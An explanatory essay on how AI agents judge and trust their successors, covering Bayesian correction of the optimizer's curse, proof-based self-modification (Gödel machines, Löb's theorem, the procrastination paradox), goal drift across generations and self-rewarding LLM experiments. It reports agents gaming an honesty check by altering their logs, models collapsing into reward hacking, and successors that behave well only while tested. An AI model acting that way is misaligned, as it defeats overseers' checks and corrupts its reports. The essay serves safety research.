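Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods. The decision-maker starts with probability distributions over the true values and the errors, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate each option's expected true value. In the example with equal variances, this turns an estimate of 3 into 1.5. If every design has errors of the same size, the correction lowers expectations but leaves the order unchanged. If error sizes differ, it can change which design is chosen. Suppose a second design estimates its own value at only 2, but its error has a quarter of the variance of the true values. Its expected value is 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6, so the predecessor should prefer it.

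Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* asked whether this correction just replaces one set of fallible estimates with another. The objection has some merit. The corrected estimates are free of the curse if the starting distribution is right, but a predecessor that misjudges the size of the errors will correct by the wrong amount. Demski and Garrabrant add that the calculation is often too hard to carry out, and that trusting it makes sense only under realizability.

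A predecessor can learn more about the errors with a *calibration test*, which compares a successor's estimates with its actual results. If designs A and B each attempt 100 roads, the predecessor will see about 80 successes from A and 50 from B. It can then treat B's estimate of 0.99 as 0.50 and choose A. This removes most of the bias that favored B.

Kaddour and colleagues applied such a correction by fitting a curve that converts GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates into realistic probabilities. The average gap between estimated and actual success fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But the original estimates barely distinguished successes from failures, and a curve that preserves their order can't improve that. Given one success and one failure, the model gave the success the higher estimate only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predecessor would learn that about a third of the solutions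 work, but very little about which ones do.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs helped in a different way. Across the three models, the share of failed solutions given an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more for failures than for successes, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) finds a similar limit in small language models doing simulated household tasks. Early in a task, untrained agents' confidence separated easy tasks from hard ones fairly well, scoring about 0.83 on the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing. But at the first step, it scored only 0.40 to 0.53 at separating attempts that would fail from attempts at the same task that would succeed.

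Rare failures are hard to test for. In the register example, a successor with a 97% success rate loses $10.60 per use on average, yet has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure. If the predecessor tests 50 such designs, there is a 91% chance that at least one will have a perfect record. Choosing a design for its perfect record reintroduces the optimizer's curse through the test results.

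The predecessor can also select less strictly, as a quantilizer does. Suppose it has a set of designs that overestimate themselves by at most 0.02 on average. Demski and Garrabrant explain that if the predecessor picks at random from the top tenth, the expected overestimate is at most 0.02/0.1, or 0.2, even if all the overestimation is in that tenth. The predecessor still needs a reason to trust the original set.

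Tests also provide little evidence about conditions they don't include. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a successor that wants to pass can behave well until testing is over. An honest successor can also fail if its work changes its surroundings in ways no test reproduced. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* suggests that such feedback might make the gap between testing and deployment heavy-tailed. And a successor that keeps learning will not keep the world model that the predecessor tested. It might pass every trial on machines without an offset, then encounter a faulty display, conclude that there is an offset after all, and write 1 and 5.

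## When the successor's way of checking its actions changes

Multiplying takes a computer longer than adding, so a successor that fills registers repeatedly could save time with a simpler checker. Suppose its checker stops testing the product and accepts any pair of numbers with the right sum. The successor still represents the goal as "the sum is 8 and the product is 12", and its belief about the write instruction is still correct. But when it considers 3 and 5, the checker confirms that 3 + 5 = 8 and accepts the licence for write(3, 5). The product is 15, not 12, so the predecessor loses $1000.

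This successor meets the own-belief criterion because its checker accepted the licence. The goal and world-model conditions also hold. Only the checker condition fails, because the licence doesn't follow from the successor's beliefs. Those beliefs imply the opposite, since the successor knows enough arithmetic to prove that 3 and 5 miss the goal. Nine ordered pairs of non-negative whole numbers add up to 8, and only two of them multiply to 12. A successor that picked one of the nine at random would lose about $773 on average.

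The fault can stay hidden if the candidates come from a good source. A successor that solves the quadratic equation only ever proposes 2 and 6, so its test of the product never rejects anything. After a thousand tests without a rejection, deleting the test looks like a harmless saving. The successor might later replace the equation-solver with a quick guesser, expecting the checker to catch mistakes. It would start to lose money only then.

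Someone who saw only the numbers the successor wrote might conclude that its goal had become "the sum is 8". But if the successor still has the old goal and examines its own checker, it has a reason to restore the test of the product. With the new goal, it would have no reason to do so.

Some shortcuts are good. Suppose another successor tests whether the two numbers add up to 8 and differ by 4, without multiplying them. If they pass, their product must be 12, because 4xy = (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 64 − 16 = 48. The predecessor should accept this checker, which is as reliable as the old one and possibly faster. The own-belief criterion accepts both shortcuts.

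### An inconsistent successor

In the limiting case, the checker accepts only valid proofs but the successor's theory contains a contradiction. Suppose the theory proves both A and not-A. For any sentence X, the successor can then argue as follows:

1. A is true, so "A or X" is true.
2. A is false, so X must be the true half of "A or X".

Let X be "if I take b, then G". The argument works for every action b, so the successor is allowed to write 3 and 5, or any other pair. If the contradiction comes from the axioms, at least one axiom is false and the world-model condition fails. If it comes from a faulty rule of inference, the checker condition fails.

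An inconsistent successor may behave normally at first. A licence permits an action only once the successor has found the proof, and a successor that looks for proofs by solving equations may never come across the contradiction. It might write correct pairs for years until a new search method finds the two-line argument above.

Löb's theorem would also be no obstacle for the successor. Its theory proves everything, including its own soundness schema, so the successor can approve any further successor. A predecessor should therefore be alarmed by a successor that can prove its own theory consistent.

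### Rewriting the proof searcher

A proof-based agent can treat its checker like any other part of its program and replace it once the old checker accepts a proof that the replacement is good. The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) presented in *Gödel Machines*. Its initial program has one part that deals with the environment and another, the proof searcher, that looks for useful rewrites of the whole program.

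The proof searcher starts from axioms about the hardware, the initial program, the environment, the rewards, the costs of computation and the utility function, together with ordinary arithmetic and probability theory. It can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so no invalid line can enter. It generates rewriting programs and proofs until it proves a *target theorem* of this form:

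*Running this rewriting program now has higher utility than letting the present program continue.*

The proof uses the machine's present axioms, and "utility" means its present utility function, typically the expected total of all future rewards. Once it has the proof, the machine runs the rewriting program, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher, the axioms and the utility function. For example, the machine could save time by replacing its axioms with theorems derived from them. It may adopt a new utility function only if the change is provably better under the old one. In an environment that rewards repeating one simple action endlessly, it might delete the proof searcher.

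Schmidhuber argues that later rewrites can't spoil the first one. The utility of a rewrite takes into account everything that happens afterwards, including any changes the new version makes to itself. The utility of letting the present program continue also takes into account every rewrite that program would find later. From this he derives a theorem that each rewrite is globally optimal, in the sense that starting it now is better than waiting for the searcher to find another.

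Suppose the machine has to fill the registers a thousand times and each multiplication costs one cent. Dropping the test of the product saves $10, while one wrong pair costs $1000 and forfeits the $20 it would otherwise have earned. The change is therefore worthwhile only if the machine expects fewer than about 0.01 errors in the thousand rounds. The proof has to cover the possibility that a later version replaces the equation-solver with a guesser.

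Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which seems too weak. Suppose one axiom falsely states that the payment depends only on the sum. The machine can then prove, without contradiction, that dropping the test of the product is an improvement, and lose $1000 the first time it writes 3 and 5. To conclude that a rewrite really is better, one must also assume that the axioms are sound.

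No part of the Gödel machine's software is permanently fixed. The machine evaluates its first rewrite using its original axioms and utility function, and evaluates the next using whatever the first rewrite left in place. Schmidhuber considers this an advantage over designs with a fixed proof searcher, which can never get rid of their own inefficiencies. The disadvantage is that the machine has to ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove.

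### Proving that a modification is safe

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, require a proof that a modification is safe. They use the design with a suggester, a verifier and a fallback policy that Soares also applies to causal graphs. Suppose the agent has observed o and is considering an action a, which may leave it running a different program. It may take a only if its verifier accepts a proof, in some theory T, that

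EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback action),

where EU is the expected utility as the agent defines it. So "safe" means that the modification is at least as good on average as the fallback, though it can be much worse than the best one available. Fallenstein and Soares compare this with the researcher Ben Goertzel's aim of an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The proof is meant to secure the second half, and the suggester has to supply the first.

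The new program may have a different suggester, fallback policy and verifier. As in causal graphs, the agent must prove in its old theory, T, that the new fallback is at least as good as the old one and that the comparisons the new verifier accepts are true. Both proofs use the old measure of expected utility.

This condition separates the two shortcuts in the register example. T can prove that the sum-only checker would accept 3 and 5 and that writing them loses $1000, so the agent has no proof that this checker is reliable. T can prove that the checker for sums and differences is reliable, because the identity behind it is a theorem of arithmetic. Löb's theorem doesn't interfere here because each checker performs only one particular calculation. But if the new verifier accepts every proof in T, the theorem prevents the agent from using this argument even to keep its current verifier.

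Fallenstein and Soares think the Gödel machine has the same problem and a second one. To rewrite itself, it must prove that the rewrite is strictly better than its fallback, which is in effect to remain a Gödel machine. But it can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could prove anything about any policy, and it might happen to adopt the best one. Since the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that a rewrite would do better.

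The second problem seems less serious when delay reduces the reward. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that could earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but is still in a long set-up phase. Pressing now is better than any plan that starts later, even one the machine would find by luck. The objection is harder to answer for a rewrite that might bring a modest gain in the distant future.

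### Language models that grade their own answers

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that nobody had a feasible way to build a Gödel machine until language models became capable agents, and that later systems relaxed the demand for proof. Experiments with learning systems use weaker checks than proof, such as the system's own evaluation of its work, and the evaluator often changes along with the system.

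In an early example, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples, selected because their scores agreed with human rankings. This first version then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer from 0 to 5. Yuan and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-graded answers and trained a second version to prefer the better-graded one. The second version graded its own answers in the same way to produce the training data for the third.

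They compared each version's grades with human rankings kept out of the training data. They also measured how often GPT-4 rated each version's answers above those of GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models.

| Version | Agreement with people on which of two answers is better | Exact agreement on the whole ranking | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on instructions only | 65.1% | 10.1% | – |
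| First | 78.7% | 13.1% | 9.9% |
| Second | 80.4% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Third | 81.7% | 14.3% | 20.4% |

The model became better at judging as well as writing, although nobody gave it further grading examples. Of the 16.6-point improvement in pairwise agreement, however, 13.6 points came from the examples based on human rankings and only three from self-training. The third version still disagreed with people on almost one pair in five. Its answers were also more than twice as long as the first version's, and Yuan and colleagues warn that graders tend to prefer longer answers. If the model grades longer answers more highly, training on those grades could keep making its answers longer. In a small blind comparison, the researchers also preferred the later versions, so length probably doesn't explain all of the improvement in the answers.

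The design resembles the own-belief criterion only loosely. The second version learned to write answers that the first version graded highly, so the first version's grades shaped it more than its own did. The finished model could still give an answer that it would grade badly. Yuan and colleagues ran only three iterations in a single setting, and they expect the improvement to level off.

Later results are mixed. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) tried a similar method on a smaller Llama model. The model's win rate rose slightly in the second iteration, to about 22%, then fell in the third to between 17% and 20%, depending on whether one corrects for length. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts in every iteration may have caused the drop. By contrast, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had models grade single steps of mathematical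 reasoning and reports that they remained good judges across iterations.

A model can also reward itself without writing out a grade. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses as the reward the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives to an answer. Each round of training aims to shift the log-odds between two answers by their current value. If it does this exactly, with no scaling factor, each round squares the odds.

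Suppose a successor gives the wrong pair, "3 and 5", a probability of 0.6 and the right pair, "2 and 6", a probability of 0.4. The odds on the wrong pair start at 1.5 and rise to 2.25, 5.1 and 25.6 over three rounds, which brings its probability to 0.96. If the successor had started with 0.6 on the right pair, the same training would have made it just as confident in that one. The method can make a model use what it mostly knows more consistently, but the calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

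### Training on agreement with oneself

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) replaced the grade with a vote among the model's own answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted each mathematical problem 32 times, and its most common final answer counted as correct. Attempts that gave this answer earned a reward of 1, and the others earned 0. Training then made the rewarded attempts more likely, and the updated model voted on the next problems.

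Voting helps if the model is right more often than not. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model makes five independent attempts. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. If that chance is 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so the training usually rewards the wrong answer.

At first the method worked well. Shafayat and colleagues trained the model separately on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. At its best, it solved about twice as many as before training. With two of the training sets, it essentially matched the best results of a model trained with the correct answers. With the third, harder set, DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final performance of a model trained with the correct answers.

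On DAPO, the model's accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed as its reward rose sharply. The model had begun producing almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the problem. Its attempts therefore all agreed, which earned it close to the maximum reward. Training with the correct answers kept improving the model past this point. A similar collapse occurred on one of the easier sets after longer training.

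Two other papers describe this failure in more detail. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states a proposition that, for a given problem, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examined a smaller model after 846 steps of such training on science questions. The model gave 0 as its final answer to both a question about dissolving sugar and one about the top speed of a wheel, and received full reward each time. Its working contained the correct results, including 68.4 grams for the sugar. As with the successor and its sum-only checker, the information needed to detect the error was available, but the check didn't use it.

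Of these experiments, majority voting comes closest to the own-belief criterion, because it uses the current model's votes to judge that model's answers. The rule for counting votes stayed the same while the model casting them changed, and the collapsed model passed its own test almost perfectly. But agreement among attempts is not the same as a belief that the answer is right. The training also rewarded the model for agreeing with itself, which pushed it towards whatever made agreement easy. A predecessor could use the own-belief criterion to inspect a finished successor without creating this pressure, and the experiment can't show how often such a successor would have a bad checker.

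Shafayat and colleagues tested several ways to avoid the collapse:

- They let the original model vote once on every problem and used those answers throughout. Training became much more stable and worked about as well. But a frozen vote can't improve, and if the original majority was wrong, the answer stays wrong.
- They stopped training when accuracy began to fall on a small set of problems with known answers. One per cent of DAPO was enough to find a point close to the peak.
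- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. The model kept improving through three passes over this subset, even when they chose the easy problems by how strongly the model agreed with itself.

Stopping early requires outside information about which answers are right. Choosing easy problems by how often the model's answers agree does not require this information, but it presumably works because the model is more often right about such problems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys newer safeguards, such as comparing answers to related questions or intervening when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. It concludes that these make the model less likely to confirm its own mistakes, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

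### Testing new versions instead of proving them better

A system can also use outside tests to judge its rewrites. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that, without restrictive assumptions, proving that a change to an AI system will be beneficial is impossible in practice. Their system therefore tests each change on programming tasks. It starts with one coding agent, a Python program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent reads the records of its own failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins an archive from which the system picks the next agents to modify themselves. Agents with high scores and few descendants are most likely to be picked.

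After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Runs did worse when the editing agent couldn't improve or when the system kept only the latest version.

Most agents attempted at most 60 SWE-bench tasks, so chance can make their scores misleading. At a true success rate of 40%, a score from 60 tasks has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. However, the best agents attempted 200 tasks, and their improvements carried over to a newer language model and to different tasks. With the newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% and the best one 59.5%. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the first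 agent, without having seen them during its development.

Some of the successful changes affected how the agents checked their own work. For instance, agents learned to make several attempts at a task and let a language model choose the best one. So a new way of checking can be a real improvement. But the tasks, their tests, the language model and the rules for choosing agents from the archive all stayed fixed. The experiment measured each version with outside tests rather than the agents' own judgement, so it is a poor match for the own-belief criterion and can't show whether the agents would have chosen good successors without the tests.

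The Darwin Gödel Machine also keeps versions that score worse than their parents. The line that led to its best agent on SWE-bench included two such versions. A Gödel machine could accept a lower-scoring version only after proving that doing so was worthwhile. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the later Huxley-Gödel Machine is meant to come closer to the Gödel machine ideal by using a measure that covers an agent's whole line of descent. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Their gains across several domains show that such editing can be useful, but provide little evidence about whether a system's own standard of success remains reliable.

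Fixed tests can also fail if the successor controls what they measure. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop their agents from falsely claiming to have run a program and making up its output. They wrote a check that searched the agents' records for signs of this and gave a score from 0 to 2. One agent reached 1.67 by honest means, including a filter that removed invented output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its line, but it still had the fault. It had disobeyed its instructions by changing how it kept its records, so the check no longer found anything wrong.

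The check itself never changed. A successor could do the same in the register example by writing 3 and 5 and reporting 2 and 6 to a checker that tests both the sum and the product. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was less common when they hid the check's code from the agents. They also suggest building a part that the system cannot modify and that could evaluate the rest of the system and stop it if necessary. For this to work in the register example, that part would have to read the registers directly.

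## What happens over many generations of successors

A fault too small to matter in one successor can grow when that successor builds another. Call the first agent in a chain of successors the *founder*. Three tests could apply along the chain:

- **Own-belief test:** each agent takes only actions that it judges to achieve its own goal.
- **Predecessor test:** each agent's immediate predecessor approves it, by the standards the predecessor has at the time.
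- **Founder test:** each agent satisfies the founder's standards, however late it comes in the chain.

Suppose the founder wants a road at least four metres wide, and each agent accepts a successor whose minimum width is up to 5% below its own. The table shows the narrowest road a later agent could aim for and still be accepted.

| Generations after the founder | Own-belief test | Predecessor test | Founder test |
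|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any width | 3.80 m | 3.80 m |
| 14 | any width | 1.95 m | 3.80 m |
| 45 | any width | 0.40 m | 3.80 m |
| 100 | any width | 0.02 m | 3.80 m |

The own-belief test doesn't limit change even in one step, since the founder's immediate successor could have the goal "0 = 0" and pass. The predecessor test rules that out. But under that test each agent measures the 5% from its own minimum, so after 45 generations the road can shrink to a narrow footpath. The founder test allows a total loss of only 20 centimetres.

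The predecessor test limits total drift if it has no tolerance. Suppose each agent approves only a successor whose goal implies its own. Implication is transitive, so the hundredth agent's goal implies the founder's. But every agent has to check its own successor correctly, using a checker that may itself be new. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that revise their own improvement mechanism. If the revised mechanism selects future successors, the guarantees established for the old one need checking again.

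In the essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts because he could do a lot of good with the money, and the offer is repeated. Suppose every version of Gandhi is comfortable with a version up to 5% more murderous than itself, but no more. The original Gandhi plans to stop after five pills, but the Gandhi who has taken five is willing to take five more, and this repeats until he is killing people.

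The essay's remedy is for the original Gandhi to commit himself to a limit. He could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. This is a founder test, and it needs the friend to enforce it because the later Gandhi will want to move the limit. A founder that no longer exists can't apply its own test either. If it leaves the job to its descendants, they will interpret its standards with whatever concepts and checkers they have by then.

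*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) applies one part of the founder test to a language model that repeatedly improves its own work. It scores changes in meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution against the initial model instead of the preceding version, so that it catches small changes that add up to a large one. The process stops if the score passes a threshold. Such a score measures how far the model has changed, so a large improvement can also raise it.

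The founder's standards may also be of no use in judging a much later agent. MIRI writes that the successor has to decide what to do in situations that the initial agent "can't even understand". For example, a founder that knows only about roads can reject a footpath, but it has no standard for judging a proposal to move the city. Judging is harder still if the ontology changes, because the founder's terms may have no exact counterpart in the new one.

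LessWrong's *agi chaining* describes Stuart Armstrong's proposal "Chaining God", in which people would trust an artificial general intelligence simple enough for them to understand, which would check a more advanced one, and so on up the chain. Each agent can improve only as far as its creator can still understand it, which is meant to keep every comparison feasible. The Alignment Forum version of the entry adds that supervision at every level would slow development, and that Armstrong lists several ways the idea might never work. The proposal relies on the predecessor test, so it also needs a reason to think that small losses of meaning won't add up.

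### How small risks accumulate

Assume that each generation preserves the relevant meaning of the goal with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all of 100 generations preserve it is then

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If each generation has a 1% risk of failure, the probability that the chain has had no failures falls below one half at the 69th generation. To have a 0.99 chance of getting through 100 generations, each generation would need a success probability of about 0.9999. A 1% risk may be quite reasonable for a single successor, but a predecessor shouldn't assume that it is acceptable at every generation of a chain.

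If we don't assume that generations fail independently, and know only that each has a 1% chance of failure, the chance that all 100 succeed could be anything from 0 to 0.99. It would be 0.99 if all the failures came from one defect in the founder's design, so that either every generation in a chain failed or none did, and 0 if exactly one generation in every chain failed.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that later updates can build on earlier mistakes, and that a system may reinforce its evaluator's blind spots if it revises the evaluator using outputs the evaluator selected. If errors compound this way only after the meaning has changed, the figure of 0.37 stays the same but recovery becomes less likely. If small, harmless-looking errors make the next generation more likely to lose the meaning, the figure is too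 high. Nobody has a measured value to replace 0.99, so the calculation shows only how quickly a small risk can grow.

### The procrastination paradox

A chain of successors can also fail even if the agents never change. Suppose the goal is for some agent to press a button, no matter when. At each step, the agent in charge can press the button or leave it to an identical successor, which will face the same choice at the next step. The agent must press the button unless it has proved that some later agent will.

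Write P for "some agent presses the button at some time". Each agent can reason as follows:

1. If I leave the button, the next agent will either press it or leave it.
2. If the next agent presses it, P is true.
3. If the next agent leaves it, that agent has proved P.
4. Whatever the next agent has proved is true, so P is true in this case as well.
5. So if I leave the button, P is true, and I may leave it.

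The same argument applies at every step, so no agent ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*, by analogy with a person who always plans to do something later.

The argument depends on the fourth line, which gives the agent unrestricted trust in a successor that reasons in the same theory T. This means that T contains its own soundness schema, which no sound theory can do. The first three lines correctly describe how the agents work, so if the fourth were available too, T would prove P in a world where P is false. Löb's theorem shows more directly that T would prove P, whether or not anyone was going to press the button.

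Fallenstein and Soares compare this with an agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can't prove its own soundness, so the agent never gets past the third line. It presses the button because it has no proof that leaving it is safe. In this example the Löbian obstacle protects the goal. But it also blocks harmless rewrites, so a solution has to let agents trust their successors when they have good grounds, without letting them put off pressing the button forever.

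Nothing has drifted here, because every agent has the same goal representation, world model and checker, and judges that leaving the button unpressed achieves the goal. They all pass the own-belief test, each would approve the next, and the founder would approve them all. The fault is an axiom the founder already had, so comparing later agents with the founder can't reveal it. Watching them doesn't help much either, because the button might always be pressed later.

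### Consistent agents that still procrastinate

A theory with its own soundness schema is inconsistent and so proves everything, but the paradox also affects consistent agents. Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an infinite series of theories, each of which extends ordinary arithmetic and proves the next one sound. The theories may be consistent, but they have only *nonstandard* models, in which the numbers include extra ones larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Such a theory can prove "there is a time at which some agent presses the button" when the only time that fits is one of these extra numbers, which no agent ever reaches.

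Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the problem. According to Demski and colleagues, Armstrong noted that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he didn't show what such agents would preserve. The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* constructs a probabilistic version of the paradox. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult it. Let bᵢ be the probability that agent i or some later agent presses the button. Agent i must press if bᵢ₊₁ is below 1, and may either press or not press if it equals 1.

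Suppose some bᵢ were below 1. Then bᵢ₊₁ would also be below 1, since bᵢ covers agent i + 1 and all its successors. Agent i would therefore have to press, which would make bᵢ equal to 1, a contradiction. So every bᵢ equals 1, and no agent has to press. The agents can then all be certain, without inconsistency, that someone will press the button, even though none of them does.

Some commenters on the post found the paradox hard to take seriously, because real agents don't have infinite time and many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems. The reply was that people immediately see that someone has to press the button, even in the infinite case, so a theory that fails to reach this conclusion doesn't capture how people reason. The doubters seem right that the paradox poorly predicts what a real machine would do. It is more useful for checking a proposed rule of trust, since a rule that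 lets an agent prove a falsehood here may let it prove others elsewhere.

### Deadlines, discounting and weaker trust

A commenter on the same post traces the paradox to a missing base case. Each agent's trust depends on the next agent's, and the chain has no last member whose action the others can rely on. A deadline gives the chain a last member. Suppose there are 100 agents and the last must press the button if nobody has done so. The 99th can prove this from the last agent's program, the 98th can prove that one of the next two will press, and so on. None of them has to assume that another agent's proofs are true.

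The deadline guarantees only that someone presses in time, so all the earlier agents may leave the job to the last one. If the machine has a 1% chance of breaking at each of the 99 steps in between, and the agents have overlooked this, the chance that it still works at the end is again about 0.37. A deadline also changes the goal, because an agent that could succeed only at step 101 would count as a failure, although the original goal had no time limit.

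The chain of ever weaker theories limits how long its agents can delay. If they faced the button, the agent with the weakest theory could no longer justify leaving it unpressed, and would press it.

With *discounting*, later success counts for less. If pressing the button now is worth 1 and each step of delay reduces the value by 1%, waiting is worth at most 0.99. An agent that waits only after proving that waiting is at least as good as pressing now will therefore press, provided its theory is sound. But discounting also makes later disasters count for less. At the same rate, a loss of $1000 a thousand steps from now counts as about four cents, so an agent would accept that loss in exchange for $20 today. One participant in the thread asked whether a wonderful civilisation that existed for some length of time and then died could be almost as good as one that existed indefinitely. Discounting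 implies that it could, if it lasted long enough.

Agents can also make do with weaker trust. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, modifies a construction by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff so that each theory proves only that the next is consistent. The nth theory is ordinary arithmetic plus this axiom:

*If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then theory n + 1 is consistent.*

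As in the original construction, each theory can verify the condition for its own n but not for every n. If ZFC is consistent, all the theories in the chain are sound, which was not true of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's original version. The theories' mathematical strength, by one standard measure, eventually stops falling, so agents can build successors of similar strength indefinitely.

Consistency is enough for goals of the form "this never happens". Suppose a successor wrongly proves that its action will never destroy the world. Then the world ends at some particular time, and if the world is computable, a finite calculation shows this. The successor's theory can prove the result of that calculation, which contradicts the earlier proof, so a successor with a consistent theory can't make this mistake. But it can wrongly prove that someone will press the button. If nobody ever does, no finite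 calculation shows this, and the false belief need never lead to a contradiction. Fallenstein's weaker trust therefore doesn't cover goals like pressing the button at some time.

Fallenstein and Soares combine it with discounting to cover more cases. After any step, the remaining rewards can total at most the sum of the remaining discount factors. The agent can therefore restate "this action is at least as good as the fallback" as the claim that a comparison over a finite stretch of time never fails, however long the stretch. This claim has the "never" form as long as the rewards and discount factors are computable.

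Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, report that a program can list an endless chain of *1-consistent* theories, each of which proves that the next is 1-consistent. Whenever a 1-consistent theory proves that some checkable event happens at some time, the event does happen. Agents with such theories could not all leave the button unpressed because they had proved that a later agent would press it, since the button would then never be pressed and their proofs would be false. At least one agent would have to press it, though the result doesn't show which one.

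No program can list an endless chain of theories in which each proves the next *2-consistent*. Agents therefore can't indefinitely pass on the trust that 2-consistency provides, which extends to claims such as "from some day on, the road stays open for ever". The chains that do exist for weaker conditions generally rely on self-reference or other special tricks. Ordinary arithmetic can't prove, about such a chain as a whole, that each theory in it proves the next one consistent, so a designer who wanted that assurance would have to reason in a stronger system.

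### Trust that depends on the order of search

Agents that share one theory can sometimes trust one another without any of these remedies. Suppose each agent in an endless chain can continue, quit or explode:

- Quitting pays the agent $1 and ends the chain.
- Continuing pays it $2 if no later agent explodes, and costs it $10 otherwise.
- Exploding costs it $10.

All the agents reason in ordinary arithmetic. Each has a list of statements like "if I quit, I get $1", and it acts on the first one that has a proof. (The model ignores how long the search would take.)

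Suppose every list starts with "if I continue, I get $2". Let C be the sentence "every agent continues".

1. Suppose arithmetic proves C.
2. Then it proves that no agent explodes, and so that any agent that continues gets $2.
3. The first statement on every list therefore has a proof, so every agent continues, and C is true.
4. Arithmetic can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if C is provable, then C". By Löb's theorem, it proves C.

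The agents therefore all continue, which is the best outcome. Löb's theorem, which usually blocks trust between equals, here provides it.

Suppose one agent's list instead starts with "if I explode, I get $3". The statement has no proof, so this agent won't explode. But if arithmetic were inconsistent, the statement would have a proof and the agent would explode. Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the agent's predecessor can't rule this out. The predecessor therefore can't prove that continuing pays $2, so it goes on to "if I quit, I get $1", proves that, and quits. Earlier agents can't rule out the explosion either, so they quit too.

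If every list started with "if I quit, I get $3" instead, the agents would all still continue. This statement has no proof either, and if arithmetic were inconsistent, the next agent would only quit, which would not harm its predecessors. Whether these agents trust one another depends on which false statement a successor checks before the true one, even though no agent ever acts on the false statement.

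## Judging the successor by its predecessor's beliefs and goals

A successor can pass the own-belief criterion entirely by its own standards. A predecessor could instead judge by the predecessor's standards, predicting what the successor will do and scoring the results with the predecessor's utility function. A predecessor that wants a road would then reject a successor with the goal "0 = 0", because that successor has no reason to build one.

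### Three ways to score the future

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent agent will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions pursue the same one. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter find that whether this claim holds depends on how the agent scores the future.

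At each step, an agent in their model picks an action in the world. It also picks the policy or utility function that it will have at the next step, which may be the one it already has. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is below 1. Let h be the history so far, a the agent's combined choice and h′ the history one step later. Write uₜ and π for the agent's present utility function and policy, and uₜ₊₁ and πₜ₊₁ for the ones that a installs. The agent can then score its choice in three ways:

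- **Hedonistic:** Q(h, a) = E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- **Ignorant:** Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- **Realistic:** Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γV(h′, πₜ₊₁)]

V is the value of continuing from h′ under the policy shown, which the agent calculates by applying the same formula to later steps. A hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have just after that step, while ignorant and realistic agents use uₜ for the whole future. An ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, even if it modifies itself. Only a realistic agent takes into account that the new policy will choose its actions.

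Suppose an agent fills registers once a day. A day's work is worth 0.8 on average, an idle day is worth nothing, and γ is 0.9. The agent will work today either way, but it can keep its utility function or replace it with one that scores every outcome 1. After the replacement it would have no reason to work, so suppose it would stop.

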